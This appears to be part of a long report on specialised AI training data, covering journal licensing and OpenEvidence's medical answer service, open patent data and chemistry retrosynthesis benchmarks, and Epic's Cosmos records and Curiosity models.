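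The lawsuit against Anthropic has made more information public than the publishers' licences have. The settlement came with a searchable list of the books it covers, so that authors could claim their money. The list includes only books that Anthropic downloaded and that met the legal conditions, and it doesn't show which books went into which model.

Publishers already attach conditions to their sales and could add better ones. Wiley says it has built citation and attribution requirements into its technical work with Anthropic, which should help readers trace an answer to its source. It could also require developers to let accredited researchers check a test set against the list of delivered articles, which would not reveal the price. Wiley has also joined the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific problems, where its role includes advising on how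 to validate models against scientific evidence. A company that sells training data would be well placed to give that advice, but it would also have a commercial interest in what it recommends.

Testers can work around the missing list by writing questions from articles published after a model's training ended. Kissner estimates that journals worldwide publish more than 14,000 new peer-reviewed articles a day. The method works for a model answering from memory, but a product with a live feed may look up the new article, in which case the test measures its search and reading.

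The tester also needs the right to use the articles. A university researcher who pastes paywalled text into a commercial AI tool to check an answer may be breaking the library's contract. Writing questions from openly licensed papers is safe, but developers could already use those papers without buying a licence, so the test would reveal little about what the paywalled articles added.

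## OpenEvidence: a medical answer service built on licensed journals

OpenEvidence answers doctors' clinical questions from medical literature, much of which it licenses from journal publishers. The company launched the service in 2023 and gives it free to verified US clinicians. Because the service depends on other companies' text, it is a good test of the publishers' claim that peer-reviewed material makes AI reliable.

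OpenEvidence has spread quickly among US clinicians. A study published in JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, in October 2026 covered about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the service grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary for Swiss doctors, adds that 33.1% of questions concerned treatment and 13.9% diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field. The study measured use and did not assess whether the answers were right, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

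### How it answers and who pays

A doctor might ask OpenEvidence how soon after delivery to recheck the blood sugar of a patient with prediabetes. The service finds relevant guidelines and studies, and a language model writes a short answer with references. The founder, Daniel Nadler, calls it a search engine because it gives sources for every query, according to a review by a librarian and a graduate library assistant at the University of Toronto (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026). The company says it trains its models on peer-reviewed literature instead of the open internet. In July 2026 it announced EvidenceGrade, which rates the strength of the evidence cited beneath each answer (OpenEvidence, 2026).

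Drug companies pay for the service by advertising on it. Sacra, an analyst firm, estimates in *OpenEvidence monetizes physician attention* that adverts sell for $70 to $150 per thousand views, compared with about $500 a seat for UpToDate, a reference service that hospitals buy. At $100 per thousand, a doctor would have to see 5,000 adverts, about 20 every working day for a year, to bring in as much as one UpToDate seat. In December 2026 the company also began offering US hospitals free system-wide deployment, according to Hughes's *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (2026). An EHR, or electronic health record, is the software in which hospital staff keep patients' notes.

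OpenEvidence's advertising policy keeps adverts separate from generated answers, but the company can change the policy at any time. The comparisons with general models described below did not test whether advertising affects the answers.

### The publishers' deals

| Publisher | Announced | What OpenEvidence gets | Disclosed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM Group | February 2025 | Everything since 1990 from the New England Journal of Medicine and four sister titles | Multi-year |
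| JAMA Network | June 2025 | Full text of 13 journals | Multi-year |
| Wiley | March 2026 | Over 400 journals and reference books, and the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews | Five years, "multimillion-dollar", with a small Wiley stake in OpenEvidence |
| Springer Nature | August 2026 | Peer-reviewed content from its portfolio | Subscription, with attribution and links to the original |

The NEJM terms come from OpenEvidence (2025), and the JAMA terms from Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. Kissner gave investors the Wiley terms in the *FQ3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The last row comes from *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026). Wiley's deal includes Cochrane's reviews, which pool the results of trials on a medical question, because Wiley publishes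 them.

None of the parties has announced an exclusive deal, and at least three of the publishers supply other AI companies. Abridge (2026), which sells AI software that works from doctors' conversations with patients, announced agreements with NEJM Group and the JAMA Network in April 2026, and Wiley delivers articles to users of Claude and Perplexity. The contracts are private, so a publisher could still have promised OpenEvidence exclusivity over some narrower use.

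A rival can therefore buy much of the same text, but it has to negotiate with each publisher, and nobody has disclosed exact prices. Wiley's stake in OpenEvidence also gives it a reason to want the company to beat its competitors. Kissner called the arrangement "a template for many others". OpenEvidence could lose a publisher's articles when a contract ends, but it is less exposed than Alexi was because it has several suppliers.

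### Rivals that own their text

Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch information company, owns UpToDate, a collection of articles in which doctors review the evidence on a topic and recommend what to do. UpToDate Expert AI uses those articles to answer questions. Elsevier sells ClinicalKey AI, which relies heavily on Elsevier's own journals and textbooks. Fierce Healthcare reports that Elsevier also had an early partnership with OpenEvidence.

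Because UpToDate owns its text, its editors can rewrite an article when a guideline changes, and later answers can draw on the new version. OpenEvidence has to find both the old and the new papers and work out which one applies. But it can search far more papers, which may help a doctor whose unusual question depends on a paper that no UpToDate article discusses.

OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored almost the same in the one large test that included both. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that OpenEvidence scored 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4% on medical licensing exam questions, and 62.6% and 61.3% on a benchmark of realistic health conversations. General models did better than either. Neither that test nor the main study that contradicts it included ClinicalKey AI.

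### Two comparisons with opposite results

Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, published the first comparison in Nature Medicine on 12 June 2026. They tested three general models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) against two specialist tools, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence. According to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), a panel of three AI models graded the answers to 500 questions from two public benchmarks, MedQA (exam questions) and HealthBench (conversations). Gemini scored highest on MedQA, with 97.4%, and GPT scored highest on HealthBench, with 88.0%.

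The journal's peer reviewers objected that general models had trained on the benchmark answers, so the team added 100 questions based on doctors' real queries. Twelve doctors graded the answers without knowing which tool had written them, and the general models won again. Two outside researchers told Spichak this test was the most persuasive part of the study, although one, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, thought fluent, conversational answers would have an advantage.

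Later in June, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. On each of five criteria, doctors chose the better of two anonymous answers to the same question or called them equal. OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on all five.

| | NYU Langone | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100, from a hospital's ChatGPT system | 620, from OpenEvidence users |
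| Doctors grading | 12, at one institution | 149, in 36 states |
| Method | Score each answer against a rubric | Choose between two answers |
| Questions published | A sample | All |
| Winner | General models | OpenEvidence |

Feng and colleagues report each tool's win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. Doctors judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in about 15%, and equally accurate in the remaining 40%, a win difference of about 30 points. In the main analysis, OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy averaged 24.7 points across its three rivals. GPT-5.5 averaged minus 21.1, and the other two were close to zero.

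Each kind of tool did better on questions that its own users had asked. This may be because doctors send OpenEvidence the questions it handles well and ask ChatGPT about other things. That can't be the whole explanation, because both teams also used HealthBench questions and still disagreed. On those, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy shrank to 14.1 points. The teams also differed in how they graded answers and which versions of the models they tested.

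Bias in the AI graders is an obvious possible explanation for the NYU result. When Feng and colleagues asked the three general models to repeat the doctors' grading, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings were slightly negatively correlated with the doctors'. But the AI graders generally agreed with the doctors that OpenEvidence was best, so they are not always biased against specialist tools.

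### Who gave access, and on what terms

OpenEvidence accused the NYU team of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and asked the journal to retract the paper. According to the company, the researchers had asked for an API, which lets software send questions automatically, to power a competing product, and the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann stands by the study and says the team disclosed its interests as the rules required. The team submitted the paper on 1 December 2025. Even if the company is right about the motive, that would not change the scores. A bigger problem is that the team published only a sample of the 100 real questions, so other researchers can't rerun the test. UpToDate made a similar complaint.

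OpenEvidence's objection to contaminated benchmarks is fair, but it also applies to the company's own results. In September 2026 the company announced that its Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). If leaked answers make Gemini's 97.4% unreliable, OpenEvidence needs to show that Darwin was not exposed to them.

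Feng and colleagues did get API access. OpenEvidence also supplied the questions, helped design the data collection, emailed the survey to doctors and paid those who responded. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company, though one of them, Anupam Jena, was the corresponding author of the JAMA study that included three OpenEvidence employees. The researchers reduced the risk of bias by setting the analysis plan in advance, hiding the tools' names during the analysis and publishing all the questions, answers and ratings.

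The company emailed 12,000 doctors, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half had OpenEvidence accounts. Those with accounts favoured its accuracy by 33.8 points, compared with 22.6 among those without, so familiarity explains part of the lead but not most of it.

Evaluators can test the service without the company's help by using it as ordinary users. OpenEvidence's *Network Terms of Use* (2025) reserve the platform for healthcare professionals, so this is easier for a medical school than for a computer science department. In *Promise or Precaution*, published in October 2026, 11 clinicians in six countries ran searches on ten common conditions. They rated about 88% of the results completely or almost entirely accurate, but gave only 75% for argument and evidence. Searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than searches from elsewhere. The study has only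 80 evaluations, and its own authors did the rating.

The company also promotes a study that Mayo Clinic researchers did without its funding or involvement. OpenEvidence's *Mayo Clinic study* describes the tool's performance as comparable to doctors' own decisions on common chronic conditions, but gives no numbers.

### From a licensed article to an answer

A licence lets OpenEvidence use an article, but the software still has to find the right article, interpret it correctly and summarise it without omitting anything important.

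Suppose a licensed journal publishes a trial showing that a new blood thinner prevents strokes. The trial excluded people with severe kidney disease. A doctor asks whether to give the drug to a patient who has it. The software could fail in several ways:

- It finds the trial but misses a smaller study, in another journal, that reported dangerous bleeding in kidney patients.
- It finds both papers but applies the main trial's result to a patient whom the trial would have turned away.
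- It understands both papers, then shortens "consider only with specialist advice" to "consider".

All three answers could cite a genuine paper from a leading journal. EvidenceGrade would not necessarily help, since a well-run trial is strong evidence even if the answer misapplies it. In law, Westlaw's tool made most of its errors by misreading documents, so the same weakness is plausible in medicine. According to the French-language summary *OpenEvidence*, the editorial accompanying the JAMA study also argued that a reference does not guarantee that the software interpreted the paper correctly or that the paper applies to the patient.

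One reviewer in *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) called OpenEvidence's output "essentially free from hallucinations" and complained that general models made frequent errors. This is one person's impression, and nobody appears to have published a study that systematically checks whether the papers OpenEvidence cites support its answers.

The comparison by Feng and colleagues does not fill this gap, even though source quality was one of its five criteria. Doctors in the main analysis saw the answers without citations, so the 38.8-point lead they gave OpenEvidence on source quality reflects how well supported the text seemed. The lead rose to 59.3 points among doctors who saw the citations, but the median time to submit a rating was 127 seconds, which leaves little time to open a paper after reading two answers. The method also can't produce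 an error rate, because a doctor can prefer one of two wrong answers.

One person could properly check 200 answers with five citations each in about 167 hours, or roughly four weeks of work, by spending ten minutes on each citation. The published answers from Feng and colleagues would be a good place to start. The checker would need subscriptions to the cited journals, which universities usually have.

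### Whether a doctor can check the source

Publishers and OpenEvidence can reasonably reply that software will always make some mistakes, and that a doctor can catch them when an answer links to its sources. In *Wiley and OpenEvidence Partner to Deliver Trusted Research to Physicians*, the companies promise sources that a physician can "drill into and verify". Springer Nature's terms require links back to the original research. An answer from a model's memory gives the doctor much less to check. But general models can also search the web and cite what they find, as they did for Feng and colleagues, so links alone don't distinguish a licensed service.

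OpenEvidence's licence lets its software use the full text, but a doctor who follows a link to the paper may need a separate subscription. NEJM Group, Wiley and Springer Nature did not announce free access for these readers. Doctors at a university hospital can usually read the paper through its library, while a doctor in a small private practice may see only the abstract, which might not mention that the trial excluded people with kidney disease.

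Free access covers some of the gap. Since July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health has required authors to make papers from research it funds free to read on publication. That rule does little for textbooks or for the reviews that journals invite experts to write, and Nadler singled out the New England Journal's invited reviews as a benefit of OpenEvidence's deal with the journal. The deal also lets OpenEvidence show selected figures and tables. Publishers could go further and let it display the exact passage behind each claim, so any reader could compare them.

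Even with full access, a doctor may not have time between patients to check an answer. Checking is also hardest in an unfamiliar field, where many of these questions arise. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital who prefers OpenEvidence to general models, told Spichak that following all of its recommendations for every patient would be "crazy".

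## Patents: a specialised corpus that is open by law

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for up to 20 years from the date of the application. In return, the inventor must describe the invention in enough detail for another expert to make and use it, and the patent office publishes the description. Competitors can read it immediately, and anyone can use the invention once the patent expires.

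Patent offices are therefore unusual gatekeepers. Thomson Reuters and Wiley make money by restricting access to text, but an office that hid its patents would be granting monopolies without giving the public anything in exchange. The European Patent Office (EPO) is legally required to publish the applications it receives and the patents it grants, according to its *EP full-text data*. Patent offices still decide the format, price and download limits.

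### What the offices release, and on what terms

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) lets anyone reuse its bulk data. A federal catalogue entry, USPTO's *Open Data Portal (ODP) Bulk Datasets API (Search, Product Data, and Download)*, lists the data as public domain, covering 1790 to 2025. A developer can copy the text, train a model on it and sell the result without asking permission. According to *Recent Developments in AI and USPTO Open Data* (2022), researchers added the background sections of US patents to The Pile, a large text collection, and Meta trained its early language model OPT-175B on them.

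Getting the files takes a little more effort than it used to. Since 18 June 2026, users have needed an account for the Open Data Portal, USPTO's download site, which USPTO says will limit "costly, unregistered bot traffic". Since 18 August they have also had to fill in a user profile, according to USPTO's *Update your profile in the Open Data Portal*. Programs that fetch data automatically need a free access key. USPTO could later use the accounts to set download quotas, but it could not recall the copies already in circulation, and their owners may pass them on.

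The EPO provides more for free than it used to. The current prices come from its *Patent information products*, and the 2024 price comes from its *Bulk data sets*.

| Data | Price |
|---|---|
| Full text of European applications and patents since 1978 | Free |
| Worldwide patent titles, abstracts and citations | Free (in 2024, €2,700, plus €9,100 for older records) |
| PATSTAT Global, a database for statistical research | €1,460 a year to download, free to use on the EPO's own analysis platform |
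| Full text of Swiss, French, British or Spanish national patents | €2,700 per country, plus €9,100 for older documents |
| Automated access through Open Patent Services | Free up to 4 GB a week, €2,800 for more |

A company that bought the national texts of all four countries, including the older documents, would pay €47,200. That is well under 1% of what Microsoft paid for part of Taylor & Francis's library.

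The European full text is about 3.53 terabytes compressed, so downloading it at 4 GB a week would take 17 years. Developers can instead use the separate bulk files, which the EPO updates every Wednesday. The limits mainly affect people who write programs to query the EPO's search services. The EPO allows ten search-related actions a minute on its public search site and may block robots.

The EPO's licence is stricter than the American terms. The EPO claims copyright in its databases and says it invested substantially in building them. Licensees may build and sell products from the data without paying royalties, but they must credit the EPO and may not pass on the data "as such". A benchmark of selected and labelled passages would probably count as a product, while a corrected copy of the whole collection probably would not. American patent text is therefore easier to use for datasets that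 researchers want to share.

A licensee that leaves may keep using everything the EPO has already supplied. Alexi had no such assurance when Fastcase demanded that it destroy its models. The EPO can also ask for free access to a licensee's product for monitoring. This clause is probably meant for checking that the product credits the office, since it appears beside the rules on crediting, but it shows that a data supplier can write inspection into a contract.

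Some national offices set odder conditions. The Austrian Patent Office, for example, excludes reuse that harms its reputation. This clause would rarely affect a company selling a search tool, but it might affect a researcher who used the data to argue that the office grants bad patents.

### What the offices keep back

Most offices keep an application secret for about 18 months after the first filing. In the United States, an applicant who does not file abroad can ask for secrecy until the patent is granted, and an application abandoned before then may never be published.

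The delay between filing and publication helps testers because newly published patents, like new journal articles, are unlikely to be in existing models' memory. An auditor can turn the European patents published last Wednesday into a held-out test set without asking any vendor. The inventors may have described the same work in a journal article after filing, so the auditor would have to check for that.

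Examiners' working papers are partly open. The USPTO publishes office actions, the letters in which examiners explain their objections, along with data on the earlier documents they cited. These services had all moved to the USPTO's new portal before the old one closed in April 2026. Auditors can use the data to test a patent search tool by giving it an application and checking whether it finds the documents that the examiner cited. The citations are incomplete because an examiner who has enough to reject an application has little reason to keep looking, so the test would penalise a tool for finding a better document that the examiner did not cite.

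*Natural Language Processing in the Patent Domain* (2024), a survey, criticises patent offices for leaving researchers to clean the data themselves and for sharing few orderly records of how they handled each application. Examiners also read some material that the offices do not own. According to EPO guidelines, when commercial providers supply the office's search documentation, their terms can limit what it shares, even with the national offices of its member states. An outsider may therefore be unable to repeat an examiner's search.

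The offices also have AI tools for their own staff. The EPO's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a set of slides posted by Techrights, a website critical of the EPO, lists searching before examination, classification and translation among the uses. Even though patents are published, an outsider can't measure how often such a tool misses a relevant document unless the office lets them run it.

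### Firms that sell the same text in better order

Raw patent files are awkward to work with, so companies sell cleaned versions. IFI CLAIMS sells access to a patent database through an API. According to its *Request Weighting*, most customers can make requests worth 60 to 240 units a minute. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, runs a file of European patent texts for subscribers. Its guide *EPFULL* (2026) lists the fields they can search, including claims, classification codes and the dates of those codes.

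Like Westlaw, these firms sell their own annotations on documents that anyone may copy. But a competitor to IFI CLAIMS can download much of the raw material from two patent offices and start cleaning it, whereas a competitor to Westlaw has to gather court decisions from many places. Customers pay mainly to avoid downloading and cleaning the data themselves.

### How US patents became chemistry's open dataset

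Chemists plan how to make a molecule by working backwards, a method called retrosynthesis. Aspirin, for example, is made from salicylic acid and acetic anhydride. A laboratory can buy both, so the plan is complete after one step. A new drug may need several steps, and software can suggest them if it has been trained on enough past reactions.

The large collections of past reactions were commercial. Elsevier, which also publishes many chemistry journals, sells Reaxys, a database of reactions from articles and patents. CAS sells its own collection through the search service SciFinder. A university with a subscription can look up a reaction in either, but a developer who wants millions of records for training needs a separate agreement.

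Patents offered a way round this, because a chemical patent often describes step by step how the inventors made each compound. In *Rethinking NLP for Chemistry*, Ozer, Gutowski and colleagues (2025) trace the open alternative to Daniel Lowe, who wrote software to extract reactions from the text of US patents during his doctoral research. Lowe's first set contained about 1.8 million reactions. Others then drew smaller sets from it, including USPTO-50K, whose 50,016 reactions fall into ten broad classes. Researchers who could not afford Reaxys could now train a model and compare its scores with those of other models.

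### The AstraZeneca comparison

Open data would be a poor substitute if the closed collections produced much better tools. In *Datasets and their influence on the development of computer assisted synthesis planning* (*Chemical Science*, 2020; published online November 2019), Thakkar, Kogej and colleagues compared tools built on open and closed data at the drug company AstraZeneca, which had access to all four sources they used.

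| Source | Raw records | After checks and removal of duplicates | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patents, 1976–2016 | 3.7 million | 1.2 million | Anyone |
| Pistachio, a commercial set mined from patents | 6.8 million | 1.6 million | Customers of NextMove Software |
| Reaxys | 6.5 million | 4.6 million | Customers of Elsevier |
| Part of AstraZeneca's laboratory notebooks | 0.4 million | 0.2 million | AstraZeneca |
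| All four combined | 17.5 million | 6.3 million | AstraZeneca |

The paper is sometimes associated with the figure of 17.5 million reactions, but that is the raw total. About a third were left to learn from. The experiment went as follows:

1. Software reduced each reaction to a template, a rule that records which atoms and bonds change, along with the atoms next to them.
2. A neural network learned to predict which templates would apply to a given molecule.
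3. A search program applied the 50 most promising templates to the target, then did the same to the resulting pieces, until every piece was something a laboratory could buy.
4. The team ran models trained on different sources on 1,731 compounds that AstraZeneca had designed between October 2017 and January 2019. None of these compounds was a product in the patent or Reaxys data.
5. They also tried the 125 best-selling small-molecule drugs of 2018. Of these, 47% were already in the US patent set and 70% in Reaxys.

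The model trained on Reaxys did marginally better than the one trained on free US patents, but it took longer to find a route. Adding the patents to Reaxys made the results worse, because the network had to choose among about 665,000 templates. The model trained on AstraZeneca's notebooks had fewer than 31,000 templates and did as well as or better than the larger models. The notebooks came from the same company as the test compounds, which probably helped.

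For ordinary drug chemistry, then, a start-up in 2019 lost little by using free data. But the test measured only whether the software could propose a route, and nobody ran the proposed routes in a laboratory. The models found routes for a larger share of AstraZeneca's compounds than its chemists had made. For the antiviral drug amenamevir, the model trained on US patents produced a plausible route in 3.26 seconds, but a competing reaction would have interfered with two of its steps.

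Thakkar and colleagues also warned against the field's usual score, which counts how often the model's first guess matches the recorded reaction. As they made the templates more specific, this accuracy rose, but the model found complete routes for fewer compounds. Someone choosing a tool by its published accuracy could have picked the worse planner. Few outsiders could check the comparison, because doing so would require two commercial licences and access to AstraZeneca's notebooks. The work did lead to AiZynthFinder, an open-source planning tool.

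### What researchers have found since

Newer models score much higher, but the best results depend on more than the patent records. *Order Matters in Retrosynthesis* (2026) reports that RSGPT, a model pretrained on 10 billion reactions, outperforms the paper's own much smaller system but needs massive computing resources. Chemists have recorded far fewer than 10 billion reactions, so software must have generated most of them.

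Another approach is to have the model look up similar reactions before it answers, much as legal tools use retrieval. *Reaction precedents extend retrosynthetic prediction beyond training coverage* (2026) gave general-purpose models either no precedents or five per question from one of three collections. One contained 1.2 million reactions from the standard US patent sets, another 2.7 million from a newer patent collection, and the largest 6.6 million. As the title indicates, looking up precedents helped with chemistry that the training data did not cover. A developer can therefore add a better collection without the expense of retraining the model.

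Ozer and colleagues tested how far a high score on patent data carries over to other chemistry. They used Chemformer, which predicts the product of a reaction and scored 90.9% on a widely used US patent benchmark. They generated up to 50 test cases for each of 58 dependable medicinal chemistry reactions from a published list. Accuracy was about 8% on reaction types that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the patent training data, and about 1% on those that appeared fewer than ten times.

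Software generated these test cases and nobody carried out the reactions, so some of the expected answers may be wrong. Such errors can't explain most of the collapse, because the model did moderately or very well on common reactions whose test cases were generated the same way. A further experiment suggested that the training data was the cause. The model got none of the test cases right for one way of making a triazole, a ring found in many drugs, but it got 97.4% right after training on 1,000 examples. Its score on a related reaction that was not in those examples also rose, from zero to 18.8%.

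Ozer and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to patents' focus on novelty, which leaves out textbook reactions. That explanation is incomplete, since routine steps such as Suzuki coupling, a standard way of joining two carbon atoms, are among the most frequent reactions in the set. A patent needs a new molecule, but chemists usually make new molecules with reactions they trust. The data therefore contain tens of thousands of examples of some reactions and almost none of others.

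Closed archives could fill some of the gaps. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review, notes that open structured collections remain smaller and more varied in format than industrial ones. Companies also record their failures, which authors seldom publish. At a conference, Ryabukhin (2026) described several thousand records of one reaction, including many failed attempts, from more than 20 years of work at Enamine, a chemical supplier. Different kinds of model were about equally good at predicting how much product the reaction would give, which suggested that data quality was the limit. The measurements were inconsistent even though they all came from one company.

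### Experiments that nobody ran

Patent law allows inventors to describe experiments they have not done, which US patent lawyers call prophetic examples. The inventor has to write them in the present or future tense and reserve the past tense for work that took place. An inventor who breaks this rule can lose the right to enforce the whole patent.

In *Prophetic Patents*, Freilich (2019) used this rule of grammar to count fictional examples. She bulk-downloaded 2.2 million US patents and applications in chemistry and biology and wrote a program to sort their 12.3 million examples by tense. At least 17% of the examples in granted patents were fictional. A patent agent checked 100 of the program's decisions and found nine errors. The program had mistaken six fictional examples for real ones and three real examples for fictional ones, so the true share may be closer to 20%.

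One of her cases is a patent describing a 67-year-old man whose pancreatic tumour shrinks after he takes a plant extract for three years. The patient did not exist, and real experiments had found the substance extremely toxic.

Freilich then looked at 100 patents that contained only fictional examples and at one scientific article citing each. Of those articles, 99 did not make clear that the experiments were hypothetical. That count somewhat exaggerates the harm, because some articles cited the patent only in passing to show that a method was known, but it does show that scientists seldom flag hypothetical experiments.

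Supporters of prophetic examples say that they get ideas published sooner and help small firms raise money, benefits that Freilich and Lisa Larrimore Ouellette set out in *Science Fiction* (2019), an article for scientists. Freilich's figures give little support to the fundraising argument, since small companies were significantly less likely than large ones to use prophetic examples. She did not test whether the predictions came true.

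The problem is worse for a program than for a careful reader. Suppose one patent says a chemist "heated compound A with compound B and obtained compound C", and another says "heating compound A with compound B gives compound C". Extraction software may reduce both to the same record. The record omits the tense, so a model trained on it will learn the prediction as fact.

The 17% does not apply directly to reaction data, because Freilich's count includes animal tests and treatments of imaginary patients. She names SciFinder and an Elsevier patent chemistry database among the products that collect prophetic examples, so a subscription does not avoid them. Europe also allows prophetic examples, according to Inf'OGM, a French campaigning outlet on genetically modified organisms, and inventors often file the same text in several countries. Freilich wants inventors to label the examples clearly,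 which would also let developers filter them out.

### Finding the faults

Extraction also adds errors. In the supplement to their paper, Thakkar and colleagues printed faulty records from the US patent data with the numbers of the patents they came from, so readers could check the originals to see what had gone wrong. When they filtered the data, the software failed to extract a usable template from 18% of the US patent records, 22% of the Reaxys records and 28% of the Pistachio records. This comparison is rough, because a failure may mean missing details instead of a false reaction, but the paid collections did no better. Reaxys had few duplicates, while more than half of the usable US patent records were repeats.

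Freilich counted fictional experiments, and Ozer and colleagues exposed the gaps in coverage, without needing anyone's permission. Someone who suspected similar faults in Reaxys would first need a licence to check, and might breach it by publishing the faulty records.

Openness also makes it easier to detect contamination. *RetroDFM-R* (2025), which presents a retrosynthesis model, removed every reaction from its training data whose product appeared in the patent test sets, then checked all ten components of the data for leaks and found none. *Tango* (2025), a paper on planning routes from a chosen starting material, relied on models that others had trained on Pistachio. Because the exact reactions in those models' training data were unknown, it left out the PaRoutes benchmark in case the answers had leaked. Pistachio comes from public patents, but that did not help without a list of the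 reactions used in training.

Faults in the patent data can persist long after researchers find them. Seven years after Thakkar and colleagues' warnings, *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback* (October 2026) still used USPTO-50K as its standard benchmark. Researchers keep using it because a new model's score means little without older scores to compare it with. Anyone may repair the patent data, but nobody is obliged to, whereas Elsevier and CAS have paying customers who can demand corrections.

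Some researchers have volunteered to organise the open reaction data. Hasic and Ishida (2025), in *The consolidation of open-source computer-assisted chemical synthesis data into a comprehensive database*, set out to merge the scattered collections. *SynRXN*, released in 2026, records each dataset's source and licence and splits the reactions to keep close relatives of test questions out of the training data. It provides the tasks most prone to contamination only as tests, with a request that developers not train on them. But the tests are also open, so developers can download them and ignore the request.

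## Epic's Cosmos: a records company that trains its own medical model

Unlike patent offices, which must publish their documents, hospitals must keep their records confidential. Even so, the software supplier Epic has gathered records of more than 300 million patients in Cosmos. It used Cosmos to train Curiosity, a family of models that simulate what may happen to a patient next.

### How the records came together

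Epic does not own its customers' records, but hospitals that use its software keep them in much the same form. Epic can therefore pool them far more easily than a company that has to approach hundreds of hospitals and translate between their systems. Hospitals that join Cosmos contribute de-identified copies of their records, and their staff can then study the whole pool. A hospital that sees three patients a year with a rare disease may find thousands there.

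*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025), the first paper on Epic's models, reports that in August 2025 Cosmos held 16.3 billion encounters (visits, admissions and other contacts) and over 300 million patient records from 310 health systems. Most of these systems are in the United States, with others in Canada, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia. Cosmos merges each patient's records from different member hospitals. A council elected by the member organisations governs it, and patients have no vote.

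Epic also builds tools from the data, such as one that shows doctors the typical length of stay for similar patients. Only contributing health systems get the data and the tools. This gives hospitals a reason to join, and each new member makes the pool more useful to the rest. A rival would have to offer hospitals something comparable while starting with much less data.

### From a record to a prediction

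Epic announced the models in September 2025 under the name Comet, also written CoMET, and later renamed them Curiosity. For the first version, its researchers kept adults who had at least two face-to-face visits within two years of each other between 2012 and April 2025. That left 118 million patients and 115 billion medical events. They trained on 90% of the patients and kept the other 10% for testing. The models work like this:

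1. Software puts a patient's diagnoses, test results, drug orders, procedures and visits in order of time. It leaves out doctors' notes and images.
2. It turns each event into one or more codes from a fixed vocabulary of 7,105. Low-dose aspirin, whose international drug code is B01AC06, becomes three codes: B01, AC and 06. A blood test becomes two, one for the test and one for which tenth of the usual spread of results the patient's result falls into. Other codes mark the passing of time, from a few minutes to six months.
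3. During training, a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, learns to predict the next code in each patient's sequence.
4. To make a forecast, the software feeds one patient's history into the trained model, which gives a probability for every possible next code. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats the process until it has simulated, say, two years.
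5. It simulates the same patient's future again, usually 20 to 80 times in all, and counts how many of the futures contain the event in question.

A conventional medical model can be used only for the question it was trained on, but a doctor could use one batch of simulations to ask about heart attacks, hospital stays and kidney disease.

### One estimate, with numbers

Suppose a doctor wants to know a patient's risk of heart failure within two years, and the software simulates 60 futures. Heart failure appears in 9 of them, and another 45 reach the two-year mark without it. The other 6 hit the length limit before two simulated years have passed, with no heart failure so far. The method drops those 6, so the estimate is 9 out of 54, or 16.7%.

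Dropping the unfinished simulations can bias the result. A simulated patient who keeps returning to hospital generates more events and reaches the limit sooner, so the patients in unfinished simulations are probably sicker than average. If heart failure would have appeared in 4 of the 6 unfinished simulations, the full count would be 13 out of 60, or 21.7%. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, the paper on the latest model, that discarding unfinished simulations makes the remaining ones less representative.

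An estimate from 60 simulations also varies a lot by chance. A second batch for the same patient could easily give 12% or 22%. The problem is worse for rare events. In the tests of whether patients would get a disease for the first time, fewer than 1.5% of patients developed any given disease within two years. If a patient's true risk is 1%, there is a 55% chance that none of the 60 simulations will include the disease, which makes the estimate zero. For a patient with twice that risk, the chance is still 30%. The software therefore gives many patients with different risks the same score. Waxler and colleagues suspect that this is one reason for the model's weaker results on rare diseases, and found that running more simulations helped.

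### The 78 tests

Waxler and colleagues tested three sizes of model on 78 tasks. For most tasks, they also trained purpose-built models on up to five million patient histories each and compared Curiosity with the best of these. The best was usually a model built with a standard method that combines many small decision trees.

The main score was the AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who goes on to have the event than to one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The paper's appendix lists the result for every task, so readers can count how often the largest model, with one billion parameters, scored highest.

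| Type of task | Tasks | Curiosity better | Equal | Curiosity worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complications and blood sugar in type 2 diabetes | 14 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Complications in patients with high blood pressure | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Complications in patients with high cholesterol | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Flare-ups of a chronic disease | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| First diagnosis of a disease within two years | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
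| Telling similar diseases apart | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| What will happen during a single visit | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of visits, length of stay and readmission | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
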